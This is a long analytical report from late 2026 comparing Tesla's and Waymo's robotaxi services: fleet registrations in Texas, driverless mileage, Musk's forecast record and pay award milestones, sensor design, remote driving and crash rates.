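| 17 November 2026 | 1,507 (Texas) | Register, including 773 Cybercabs | IT之家 |
| 29 November 2026 | 1,107 (Texas) | Cybercabs on the register | IT之家 |
| 29 November 2026 | 518 (Texas) | Cybercabs that riders had logged | Hale |

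The figures for 17 November come from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That day Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y, and overtook Waymo as the company with the most driverless vehicles on the Texas register.

### 1,107 registered, 518 logged

*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported at the end of November that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the state register. The registered total is well supported. *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (金融界 and IT之家, 2026) gave the same number, and although all three reports drew on the same state data, that data is public. The figure of 518 comes only from Hale's report. It is plausible, since Tesla had claimed more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin seven weeks earlier, but it is less certain than the registered total.

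Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs and riders had logged 518, a difference of 589. Most of the difference could be cars that Tesla had recently registered. The register held 573 Cybercabs from late October until 17 November, when Tesla added 200. It added another 49 over the next several days and 285 on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, the largest one-day increase so far. These additions total 534 Cybercabs in less than two weeks. If riders had not yet logged any of them, they had logged 518 of the other 573, or 90%.

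The real share was probably lower, because some of the new cars must already have been carrying passengers. Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Dallas only about a week before Hale's report. A video from mid-November had shown more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas car park and more on a transporter nearby. If riders had logged 150 of the 534 new cars, for example, they would have logged 368 of the older ones, or 64%. The other 205 older cars might have been under repair, on tests, in reserve or carrying passengers who didn't log their rides on Robotaxi Tracker.

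The figure of 518 also doesn't establish how many Cybercabs are in service. If it is a running total, it includes any cars logged in September that Tesla has since withdrawn. It may also include cars seen driving empty. The number carrying passengers in a given week could therefore be below 518, or above it if many riders never log their trips.

Austin's share of the 518 is also uncertain but probably large, because Austin had offered Cybercab rides for almost three months and Dallas for just over a week. Tesla's October claim and the riders' logs both suggest several hundred Cybercabs in Austin. Austin's Model Ys would add to that number. Tesla had 734 Model Ys on the Texas register on 17 November, but the register does not show how many were in Austin.

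## How does Tesla's service compare with Waymo's?

In July 2026 Waymo was far larger than Tesla's Robotaxi, both in Austin and across the United States. By mid-October the two companies were driving similar distances in Austin with no employee in the car, but nationally Waymo was still driving about seven times as far each week. Tesla is growing much faster, though. If its latest mileage claim counts only driverless cars, Waymo was driving about three times as far nationally by the end of November.

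Driverless miles are the best basis for comparison because both companies publish them. The totals include miles driven without a passenger, so they only roughly measure how many people the cars carry.

### Austin in the summer of 2026

Waymo was already established in Austin when Tesla arrived. By the end of June 2025, when Tesla's service was about a week old, Waymo's cars had driven 3.22 million driverless miles in the city, according to EVMagz. On its safety page, Waymo puts the Austin total at 21.064 million by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, the same page had given Waymo's total as 15.789 million, so the average for the spring quarter was

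(21.064 million − 15.789 million) ÷ 13 weeks ≈ 406,000 miles a week.

Tesla had driven just over 380,000 driverless miles as of 22 July, according to its earnings call (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That total covered six months in all the cities where Tesla had driverless cars, but Waymo drove more in an average week in Austin alone.

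The number of Waymo cars in Austin can be estimated from those miles. Waymo had 3,500 vehicles nationwide in June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), and said in March that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 1,150 miles a week per vehicle, and at that rate 406,000 miles a week would take about 350 cars. Tesla probably had about 60 in use in Austin in August, based on the rides volunteers logged.

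People in Austin book Waymo's cars through Uber, which may send either a Waymo or a human driver for an ordinary ride. Tesla takes bookings through its own app and can send only its own cars. This makes waiting times hard to compare, because Uber can send a human driver when all the nearby Waymos are busy, but a Tesla customer has to wait or give up.

In tests in May 2026, Tesla completed only 75% of the bookings that analysts tried to make, at about half of Waymo's fare, according to Rallies' *Austin Tesla Robotaxi Halves Waymo Fare but Suffers Booking Failures*. Waymo's cars arrived an average of three minutes later than promised, though that figure doesn't show how long passengers waited in total. Waymo was still the better choice for a passenger who needed to be somewhere, especially since Tesla's customers sometimes waited more than half an hour in June. Tesla's low fares may have contributed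 to these problems by attracting more riders than a few dozen cars could carry. Waits have probably become shorter since Tesla brought several hundred Cybercabs to Austin.

Tesla has done better on service area. In the summer of 2025, Waymo covered 90 square miles of Austin and Tesla covered 42, according to Gizmodo. Tesla exaggerated when it claimed in June 2026 to cover the whole metropolitan area, since it was still adding the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park in December. Even so, if Waymo's area is still close to 90 square miles, Tesla's is now larger, though announcing a large area is easier than serving it.

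### "Never a real contest"

In September 2026, Tesla still wasn't publishing its driverless miles by city, James (2026) noted in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. It began doing so in October, which allowed the first direct comparison with Waymo in Austin. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles there and Waymo drove 406,000, according to Robotaxi Tracker.

Jason Scharf posted the chart on X and suggested that the battle for Austin might already be over. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." Lambert (2026) objected in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week so far with Waymo's average for April to June. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its October figure was not yet available.

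A rough estimate puts Waymo at about 490,000 miles a week in Austin by mid-October, more than Tesla's 438,000. The estimate assumes that Waymo kept growing from mid-May at its earlier pace. Its spring average of 406,000 miles a week was 26% higher than its average of about 322,000 from July 2025 to March 2026, and the midpoints of those two periods are about six months apart.

Waymo may therefore still have been ahead in the week Musk was celebrating, but probably not for long. Tesla's Austin mileage had risen 30% from the week before, and another 13% rise would have taken it past 490,000 miles. Waymo's report for the last quarter of 2026 should help settle this, but it is not due until about the end of March 2027, and a quarterly average will not show the week in which Tesla moved ahead.

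Musk was wrong about the history, because there was a contest in Austin for more than a year and Waymo was winning it easily. He has a better case about the present, because Tesla's mileage is too high for a token fleet. At Waymo's 1,150 miles per vehicle, Tesla's 438,000 miles would take about 380 cars, which fits its statement on 10 October that more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin alongside its Model Ys. If Tesla's cars were each driving less than Waymo's, the fleet must have been even larger.

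Mileage doesn't measure how many people the cars were carrying. A company can add miles by driving cars empty, either to test them or to keep one close to the next customer, and a company that has just put hundreds of new cars on the road has reason to do both. Tesla could therefore have driven more miles than Waymo in Austin while providing fewer paid rides.

### Across the United States

The nationwide figures in the same chart were very different. Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the spring, seven times the 558,000 in Tesla's best week. Waymo's average was out of date here too, so its lead in October was probably greater.

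Seven to one was probably also too low because Waymo's published total covers only five metropolitan areas (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco). The company was already operating in 11 cities in April, according to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026), so the comparison leaves out the miles driven in the newer cities.

Tesla's driverless service was concentrated in Austin. If its best national week was also its best in Austin, Tesla drove about 120,000 miles that week in the other five cities combined. Waymo drove twice that distance in an average spring week in Atlanta, the smallest of its five areas by mileage. It averaged almost 1.2 million miles a week in each of its Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay Area services.

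Those five Tesla cities were all new. Dallas and Houston opened on 18 April 2026 and Miami on 3 July, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026), and Orlando and Tampa followed on 21 July. Tesla went from one city with driverless cars to six in about three months, but had added no more by mid-October. The six exclude the Bay Area, where California's permit rules require an employee on board.

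In June, before the Florida launches, the research firm Autnmy AI ranked Waymo first in the world and Tesla fifth in its index of robotaxi companies. Three Chinese companies, Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, ranked between them because they were expanding in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Tesla would have to beat these companies as well as Waymo to win the 99% market share that Musk has talked about.

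Waymo reports paid rides and Tesla reports paid miles, so comparing them requires an estimate of Tesla's average trip length. Tesla's total had reached 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, about 41% more than three months earlier, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026). Its cars therefore drove about 700,000 paid miles in the quarter, or 54,000 a week, including trips with an employee on board. If the average trip was five miles, which is a guess, Tesla was giving about 11,000 rides a week, compared with more than 500,000 for Waymo.

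Only the driverless mileage is available for October, so that month needs a different estimate. Waymo's cars drive about eight miles for each paid ride, including empty miles. If Tesla's cars drove the same distance per ride, 558,000 miles would mean about 70,000 rides a week. That is probably too high, since many of Tesla's cars had only just entered service.

The table puts the national figures together. Those marked "est." are the estimates worked out in this section.

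| Measure | Tesla, summer 2026 | Waymo, summer 2026 | Tesla, latest | Waymo, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with driverless rides | 6 (late July) | 11 (June) | 6 (October) | About 15 (August) |
| Vehicles | 175 registered in Texas (15 July) | 3,500 (June) | Over 1,300 (2 December) | 1,300 to 1,500 in Texas alone (November, est.) |
| Driverless miles a week | About 100,000 (late July and August, est.) | 3.90 million in five areas (April to June) | 558,000 (October); perhaps 1.5 million (late November, est.) | About 5 million (late November, est.) |
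| Driverless miles in total | 380,000 (22 July) | 271 million (30 June) | Over 10 million, if all were driverless (2 December) | About 358 million (2 December, est.) |
| Paid rides a week | About 11,000 (April to June, est.) | Over 500,000 (June) | At most 70,000 (October, est.) | About 500,000 (August) |

The table's figure for Waymo's Texas fleet is inferred from the state register, which listed 577 Waymos on 28 May, according to Bloomberg. If Tesla did overtake Waymo on 17 November, when Tesla's registered fleet grew from 1,306 cars to 1,507, Waymo must have had between about 1,300 and 1,500 vehicles registered. Waymo's Texas fleet would then have more than doubled in under six months, and its national fleet is probably now well above 3,500.

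### Tesla's ten million miles

On 2 December Tesla announced that its Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that Tesla had not said whether the total included supervised driving, or testing before the paid service began. An employee was on board for most of Tesla's early robotaxi miles, and at least 2 million of the 2.4 million paid miles driven by the end of June must have been supervised.

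Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report gave a total of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written news item. Those miles were mostly or entirely driverless, although the item mentions California, where Tesla's cars had safety drivers, among the places covered. The total is too small to include all the supervised miles. Tesla had passed 1 million driverless miles by 3 September, as Electrek reported, and it drove another 558,000 in its best week in October. Adding 2 million supervised miles would already give more than 3.5 million.

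Tesla needed another 6.9 million miles in 45 days to reach 10 million by 2 December. The calculation below assumes that all of these miles were driverless.

| Period in 2026 | Miles added | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July to 3 September | 620,000 | 101,000 |
| 3 September to 18 October | 2.1 million | 327,000 |
| 18 October to 2 December | 6.9 million | 1.07 million |

The claimed average of 1.07 million miles a week is consistent with Tesla's earlier growth, even though it is almost double Tesla's best week in October. The weekly average had already more than tripled between the first two periods. Reaching the new average would require growth of about 18% a week after 18 October, which is slower than the 30% that Tesla had just reported in Austin.

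If the 10 million included supervised miles, and these had reached 3 million by December, Tesla would have needed only 3.9 million driverless miles after 18 October, or about 600,000 a week. Its growth would have almost stopped just as it was registering hundreds of new Cybercabs and starting to use them in Dallas. With growth of 18% a week, a total that included supervised miles would have passed 10 million in mid-November, and Tesla is unlikely to have waited two weeks to announce it.

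The driverless interpretation also has a weakness, because Tesla may have had too few cars to drive that many miles without drivers. Growth of 18% a week implies about 1.5 million miles in the last week of November. Robotaxi Tracker listed just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis on 2 December, so each would have had to drive about 1,150 miles that week, the same as a Waymo. Some of the 1,300 were Bay Area cars with drivers, and others had been registered for only a few days. Tesla may have had working cars that nobody had listed yet, or it may have counted some supervised miles. Most of the 10 million miles were probably driverless, but only a breakdown from Tesla could confirm it.

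Even if all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, Waymo had driven 27 times as many, 271 million, by the end of June. At its spring average of 3.90 million miles a week, Waymo would have added another 86 million by 2 December, for a total of about 358 million, or 36 times Tesla's.

Kothari's comparison of the two companies' early growth is too favorable to Tesla. Kothari suggests that Tesla grew much faster, noting that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Those miles were mostly tests with people on board, since Waymo had reached 20 million autonomous miles by about the start of 2020 and its count of driverless miles begins only in that year. Tesla's 10 million miles exclude its equivalent testing, which it did elsewhere, including in customers' cars. Tesla also started its service after Waymo had shown that driverless taxis could work and had persuaded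 several cities to accept them.

### How fast each is growing

Waymo's growth is hard to measure because the areas included in its published mileage total have changed. According to Waymo (2026), the total first included Atlanta in the figures for March 2026, which makes growth in that quarter look faster than it was. Without Atlanta, the total was 96 million miles in June 2025, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports 127 million in September.

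In its four older areas, Waymo averaged about 2.4 million miles a week in the summer of 2025, 3.4 million over the following autumn and winter, and 3.65 million in the spring of 2026. Weekly mileage rose just over 50% in nine months, or about 1% a week, and most of the increase came before the spring.

Waymo's paid rides followed a similar pattern, doubling from about 250,000 a week in mid-2025 to 500,000 in April 2026, and reports in June and August still put them at about half a million. Waymo may have been growing throughout, since "more than 500,000" could mean 590,000. It was also opening in new cities, which the mileage for the older areas excludes. But its published figures for 2026 show no growth close to Tesla's, which was about 20% a week from July to December if the 10 million miles were driverless.

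High growth rates are easier to achieve from a small base. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, Waymo's weekly mileage in its four older areas rose by about 1.25 million miles, more than twice what Tesla's whole driverless fleet drove in its best October week. By late November, Tesla's weekly mileage may have risen by almost a million miles in six weeks, so by then it was probably growing faster than Waymo's in absolute terms as well.

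How soon Tesla could overtake Waymo depends almost entirely on whether it can keep growing this fast. Suppose that Waymo has grown by 1% a week since the spring, to about 5 million miles a week in late November, and that Tesla was then driving 1.5 million. If Tesla continued to grow by 18% a week, it would pass Waymo in late January 2027. At 9% a week, it would do so in late March. At 3% a week, which would still be very fast for most businesses, it would not pass Waymo until February 2028.

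Even the slowest of these would need many more cars. By late November the average Tesla robotaxi was probably driving about as far per week as the average Waymo, so Tesla could not add many more miles by driving its cars more. Matching 5 million miles a week would take about 4,500 cars in constant use, more than three times as many as Robotaxi Tracker had listed. Tesla had barely begun service outside Austin and would need to find enough passengers for these cars in other cities. It would also need a safety record that regulators would accept. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reported in November that crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis were rising faster than their mileage.

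## Has Tesla met its own robotaxi forecasts?

Tesla has missed almost every deadline it has set for its robotaxis. It later did several of the things it had promised, between three weeks and about eleven months late. Its forecasts of scale have been much less accurate. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020, but in December 2026 it had about 1,300.

### A million by 2020

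At an investor event on 22 April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis on the road" in 2020 "for sure", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Many would be customers' cars, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30% of the revenue from their trips, as CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reported. Tesla estimated that a car could make $30,000 a year. Musk said of some of the figures in the presentation, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

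Musk was also imprecise about what he was forecasting. At the same event he spoke of a million cars with full self-driving, and The Star (2019) reported the forecast as a million Teslas able to drive themselves by the middle of 2020. That target is easier to meet than a million robotaxis, because a car that can drive itself counts even if its owner never rents it out.

Tesla missed both versions of the forecast. It had no robotaxis in 2020. It opened a service with safety monitors four and a half years after that deadline, and began driverless rides just over five years after it. Many of the cars it was selling in 2019 came with a computer, Hardware 3, that Tesla has since acknowledged cannot run FSD unsupervised, so they will never qualify as robotaxis without a new one. Before the October 2026 earnings call, shareholders ranked a question about free upgrades for those cars fifth on their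 list. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped that question but answered others ranked below it.

### Removing the monitor

Tesla has come closest to meeting its deadlines when it has promised to start something. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 Musk expected "driverless Teslas doing paid rides sometime next year", with Texas and California as the planned locations. Driverless rides began in Austin on 22 January 2026, three weeks late, and have not begun in California.

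In January 2025, Musk set an earlier date, promising unsupervised FSD in Austin by June (Fortune, 2025). Tesla opened its service that June, but with human monitors. One of them had to stop a car from running a railway crossing as a train approached (Fortune, 2025). Tesla met this forecast almost seven months late.

On the July 2025 earnings call, Musk gave no date for removing the monitors. On the October call, he said Tesla expected "no safety drivers in large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Tesla missed that deadline, but how late it was depends on what counts as meeting the forecast. A few driverless cars were running three weeks after the deadline, and they covered the whole metropolitan area after five months. After about eight months, the rides that volunteers logged no longer had monitors. Five months is probably the fairest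 figure, since the forecast was about how much of the city would be covered.

Tesla seems to have met one of its forecast dates. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that Cybercab production would start in the second quarter of 2026, and employees were riding in Cybercabs at the Austin factory in July.

### Cars, cities and people

In October 2025, Musk said Tesla would have "500 or more" vehicles in the Austin area by the end of the year. Volunteers found 34 that December. In June 2026, Tesla had 59 vehicles in its entire robotaxi fleet, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). On 10 October, Tesla claimed to have more than 300 Cybercabs in Austin in addition to its Model Ys, so it probably passed 500 vehicles there in October or November, ten or eleven months late.

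Tesla North reported that Tesla also expected to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, including some in Nevada, Florida and Arizona. At the end of that year it was operating in two, including the Bay Area, where the cars had human drivers. By mid-October 2026 it was operating in seven, still counting the Bay Area, and none were in Nevada or Arizona.

The most ambitious of the 2025 forecasts came in July, when Musk said the service would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators approved. Six months later, Sophia and Babu's *Tesla climbs as SpaceX merger talks fuel Musk empire consolidation hopes* listed almost the same goal, reaching up to half of Americans, but by the end of 2026.

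Tesla is almost certain to miss that deadline too. In October 2026, it had driverless cars in six metropolitan areas, where about 31 million people, or 9% of Americans, live. Half the country would be about 170 million. Tesla can serve fewer than 9% of Americans because its service outside Austin was often limited to outlying areas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

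The regulatory condition excuses some of this shortfall, since California would not have let Tesla run its cars without an employee on board, but not the misses in Austin, where Waymo was already running driverless cars under the same light rules.

### The forecasts in order of outcome

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Cybercab production begins | June 2026 | Apparently met on time | Tesla North |
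| October 2024 | "driverless Teslas doing paid rides" | End of 2025 | Met three weeks late | Fortune |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised FSD in Austin | June 2025 | Met almost seven months late | Fortune |
| October 2025 | "no safety drivers in large parts of Austin" | End of 2025 | Met about five months late | Parameter |
| October 2025 | "500 or more" vehicles in the Austin area | End of 2025 | About 466 short; probably met ten or eleven months late | Insurance Journal |
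| April 2019 | "over a million robo taxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Not met; almost 999,000 short in December 2026 | Inverse |
| July 2025 | "about half the population of the US" | End of 2025 | Not met; still about 140 million people short in October 2026 | Insurance Journal |
| October 2025 | 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Not met; six short at the deadline and one short in October 2026 | Tesla North |
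| July 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the network, "confidently next year" | End of 2026 | Not yet due, but Tesla now expects to miss it by at least three months | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Up to half of Americans | End of 2026 | Not yet due, but almost certain to be missed | Sophia and Babu |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" | June 2027 | Not yet due | Lambert |

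Musk made the forecast about owners' cars on the July 2025 earnings call, where he also said Tesla hadn't "thought hard" about the details, according to Fortune (2025). Those cars can't join the network until they can drive unsupervised, which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, now expects in the second quarter of 2027.

In October 2024, Musk said Tesla would eventually make two to four million Cybercabs a year. He set no deadline, so Tesla can't be said to have missed this goal. Two years later, it had the capacity to make somewhat more than 125,000 a year, according to 苏.

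Some outside forecasts assumed that Tesla would keep to its schedule. In November 2025, Wedbush expected Tesla's market value to reach $2 trillion by early 2026 and $3 trillion by the end of that year if the company's execution stayed on track, according to Stocktwits. Tesla's market value has never reached $2 trillion at market close, even when calculated with the largest published share count.

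### The million robotaxis in Musk's pay award

Tesla revived the figure of a million robotaxis in 2025 as a condition of Musk's pay. On 6 November, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), shareholders approved an award of up to 423.7 million shares, with about 77% of votes in favour, excluding abstentions. The award has twelve equal parts, and Musk has until September 2035 to earn them.

Each part of the award has a market-value milestone. The milestones start at $2 trillion, rise in steps of $500 billion to $6.5 trillion, and end with $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla's average market value must reach the milestone over both six months and thirty days, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough. The award counts all outstanding shares. If these include the shares Musk has yet to earn, Tesla would reach $2 trillion at about $546 a share.

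He also needs one operational milestone for the first part, two for the second, and so on up to all twelve. Eight of the twelve are profit targets. The other four are

- 20 million vehicles delivered since Tesla began;
- 10 million active FSD subscriptions;
- 1 million robots delivered; and
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation.

Musk can choose which milestones to meet first, so only the twelfth part requires robotaxis. The first will probably depend on a different milestone, such as ten million FSD subscriptions. Subscriptions grew 67% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate Tesla would reach ten million by early 2030.

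The award defines a robotaxi as a vehicle that uses FSD to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". This excludes the Bay Area cars. It is unclear whether a car with a monitor in the passenger seat counts, because the definition mentions only a driver. To meet the milestone, Tesla needs a daily average of a million robotaxis in commercial operation over three months. This is much stricter than registering a million cars, although the award sets no minimum number of rides per car. Customers' cars could also count, since the award includes vehicles that others operate on Tesla's behalf.

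Tesla would have to reach a million robotaxis by about June 2035. Starting from 1,300, its fleet would have to slightly more than double every year for eight and a half years.

From September 2028, Musk can earn shares without reaching the required operational milestones if something outside Tesla's control, such as government "action or inaction", has badly hurt its chances of meeting one of the newer product goals, which include robotaxis. Tesla's market value must also have averaged the required amount over a full year. Tesla's disinterested directors decide whether the conditions are met. If regulators are slow to approve robotaxis, Musk might therefore be paid for a high share price even if Tesla lacks the fleet that was supposed to justify it.

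A takeover of Tesla would remove the operational milestones from Musk's award and leave only the market-value ones. The SpaceX merger might have qualified as a takeover, depending on who owned the combined company. But at $475 a share, the price Ives thought Tesla's shareholders would need, Tesla would still have been worth less than $2 trillion, and Musk would have earned nothing from the award.

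### How much to discount the next date

Critics think this record is a reason to discount the next date Musk gives. His dates have nearly always been too early, and when he missed the deadline for reaching half the population, he postponed it by a year. Sophia and Babu wrote that Tesla rarely sticks to his timelines.

Musk's defenders can reply that Tesla did eventually put driverless cars on the road and opened the Austin service sooner than some professionals, such as Morningstar's Seth Goldstein, had expected. Tesla's registered fleet in Texas also more than tripled between early September and mid-November 2026, so the forecast of 500 cars in Austin looks premature rather than unrealistic.

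To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a robotaxi business that arrives a year late is worth only 9% less today. Missed forecasts reduce its value more if they make the investor doubt that the business will arrive at all.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different forecasts. Since 2024, when Tesla has given a date for starting something in Austin, it has usually started within about seven months of that date. Its forecasts of how many cities or people it would serve have been far too high, even counting the recent growth. An investor could reasonably add half a year to a new launch date and give very little weight to any forecast of scale.

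Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars is harder to forecast. Adding half a year to Elluswamy's date would put its release around the end of 2027. But Tesla's better forecasting record comes from cars it runs itself in a few cities, and Musk first promised that owners' cars would work as robotaxis by 2020.

Tesla has become more careful about what it promises. Before the Austin launch, Musk called its technology "a general solution that works anywhere". BNN Bloomberg reported that he and his executives were more guarded on the July 2026 call, where Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said regulation differed from city to city. Earlier that month, Barclays wrote that many investors saw the rollout as "somewhat 'slow'", although they had thought Tesla's advantage was its ability to expand quickly.

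## What limits the growth of Tesla's driverless fleet?

In July 2026 the main limit was the driving system. Tesla had plenty of Model Ys and Texas imposed few restrictions, but Tesla trusted only a few dozen cars to carry passengers without a monitor. By December it had about 1,300 robotaxis, and the main limit now varies by state. In California, Tesla lacks the permits it needs. In Texas, the limit seems to be how quickly it can build and deploy Cybercabs. Its safety record isn't limiting growth now, though a bad crash could change that. A federal review of the Cybercab also threatens more than half of the cars Tesla has registered in Texas.

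### How the two systems drive

A Tesla robotaxi uses only cameras to sense the road. A neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, turns the images into steering, braking and acceleration. Tesla trains the software on data from its customers' cars. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the network has to infer from the images how far away a truck is and how fast it is moving. The car has no other kind of sensor to correct a wrong estimate.

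A Waymo car goes through more stages, which Waymo describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects around the car by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, while radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car combines these readings with a detailed map that Waymo keeps up to date, so its computer can focus on processing whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. AI models then propose a path. A separate safety system checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path risks a collision.

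Waymo added this check because it distrusts systems in which a single network goes straight from camera images to steering. Engineers can't easily find out why such a network made a particular decision. Waymo also tests its software in a simulator where other cars react to its car. In a replay of recorded traffic, a car that cut in front of the Waymo car would move the same way however hard the Waymo car braked.

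Tesla argues that all this is unnecessary. Compton reported that Ashok Elluswamy said on the July 2026 earnings call that experts had always insisted on lidar, radar, detailed maps and "the entire kitchen sink", and that Tesla's driverless miles had proved them wrong. Cameras are cheap, and a company that doesn't need a detailed map can prepare a new city faster. Tesla's customers also supply far more driving data than a robotaxi fleet could collect.

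The cost argument against lidar has weakened because lidar is now cheap enough to be standard on many Chinese electric cars. The evidence that Tesla's approach spreads faster is mixed. Tesla expanded to five new cities in about three months in 2026, but Waymo went from 11 cities to about 15 between June and August, so mapping can't be slowing Waymo down much. Tesla's fleet has grown much faster than Waymo's since September, but Tesla's car factories contributed at least as much to that as its choice of sensors.

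### Taking out the monitor

Removing the monitor is hard because a good monitor hides most of the software's mistakes. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 miles, and the monitor catches 19 out of 20. The car would then crash once every 400,000 miles, but without the monitor it would crash once every 20,000. To keep the same record without a monitor, Tesla would have to make the software's dangerous mistakes 20 times less frequent. Supervised driving is also a poor measure of progress, because when the monitor brakes early, nobody finds out what the car would have done.

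Waymo made a broader version of this argument in August 2026. It called improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", a peak that climbers mistake for the top. According to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Waymo argued that neither billions of simulated miles nor millions of supervised ones can replace what a system learns by driving without human backup. Waymo thinks a Level 4 system has to be designed as one from the start and then made more robust by driving with nobody at the wheel.

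Waymo has an obvious interest in making this argument, and part of it now looks wrong, because Tesla started with driver assistance and has driven millions of miles since August with no employee in the car. But Waymo may be right that a system has to learn by driving alone, since Tesla took about seven months to go from its first driverless cars in Austin to a fleet there that appeared to have no monitors.

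When a Tesla robotaxi gets stuck, a remote employee can drive it. SAE's standard distinguishes this from remote assistance, in which a person advises the car but the car still drives itself. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five Tesla crash reports in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since driverless rides began. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote employee driving at the time of the crash.

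Remote driving is risky partly because it starts in situations the software has already failed to handle. Every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but the reports can't show how risky remote driving is because a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report.

The number of times remote drivers have to take over can also limit the fleet's growth. If each of 1,300 cars needed a remote driver for five minutes a day, Tesla would need about 14 eight-hour shifts a day. If each needed an hour, it would need about 163. Tesla could hire enough drivers for either at the fleet's present size, but with 100,000 cars, an hour per car would take 12,500 shifts a day.

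In July the driving system limited the fleet's growth more than anything else did. It is much less of a limit now, at least in the six cities where Tesla runs driverless cars. Tesla's longer hours are one sign of this. In October its robotaxis still stopped at midnight, according to DoNews, and Loynds reports that the driverless Cybercabs in Austin had an 11 p.m. curfew. By mid-November Tesla was offering rides around the clock in every city it served. Loynds attributes the curfew to poor visibility at night, although a staff shortage could also explain it.

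The system still keeps customers' cars out of the fleet, and Tesla will face new problems in new cities. In August, after more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were still encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Counting crashes

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla reported 14 in Austin in the service's first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that this was one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven. For human drivers, it cited Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles and NHTSA's figure of one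 crash every 500,000 miles. The robotaxis' crash rate was therefore about four times the human rate using Tesla's figure and more than eight times using NHTSA's, even though almost all of the robotaxis had safety monitors.

Both comparisons are probably too harsh on the robotaxis. Tesla calculates its human average partly from samples of crashes that police recorded, and drivers don't report every minor collision to the police. Robotaxi companies report much smaller collisions. Tesla has reported contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour, as well as crashes in which another car hit a robotaxi from behind.

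The driverless cars' record is more relevant to growth. Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles in that time, so they crashed about once every 80,000 miles. That is better than the monitored cars' early record, which suggests the software had improved enough to make up for removing the monitor. The comparison is rough because Fortune had to estimate the monitored mileage and the driverless cars may have had easier routes.

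The table divides the driverless crashes by period. The mileage for each period is estimated from Tesla's totals of 380,000 miles on 22 July and 1 million on 3 September. The second total comes from *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles (est.) | Crashes filed | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 31 July | 500,000 | 9 | 56,000 |
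| August | 450,000 | 9 | 50,000 |
| September | 1 million | 6 | 167,000 |

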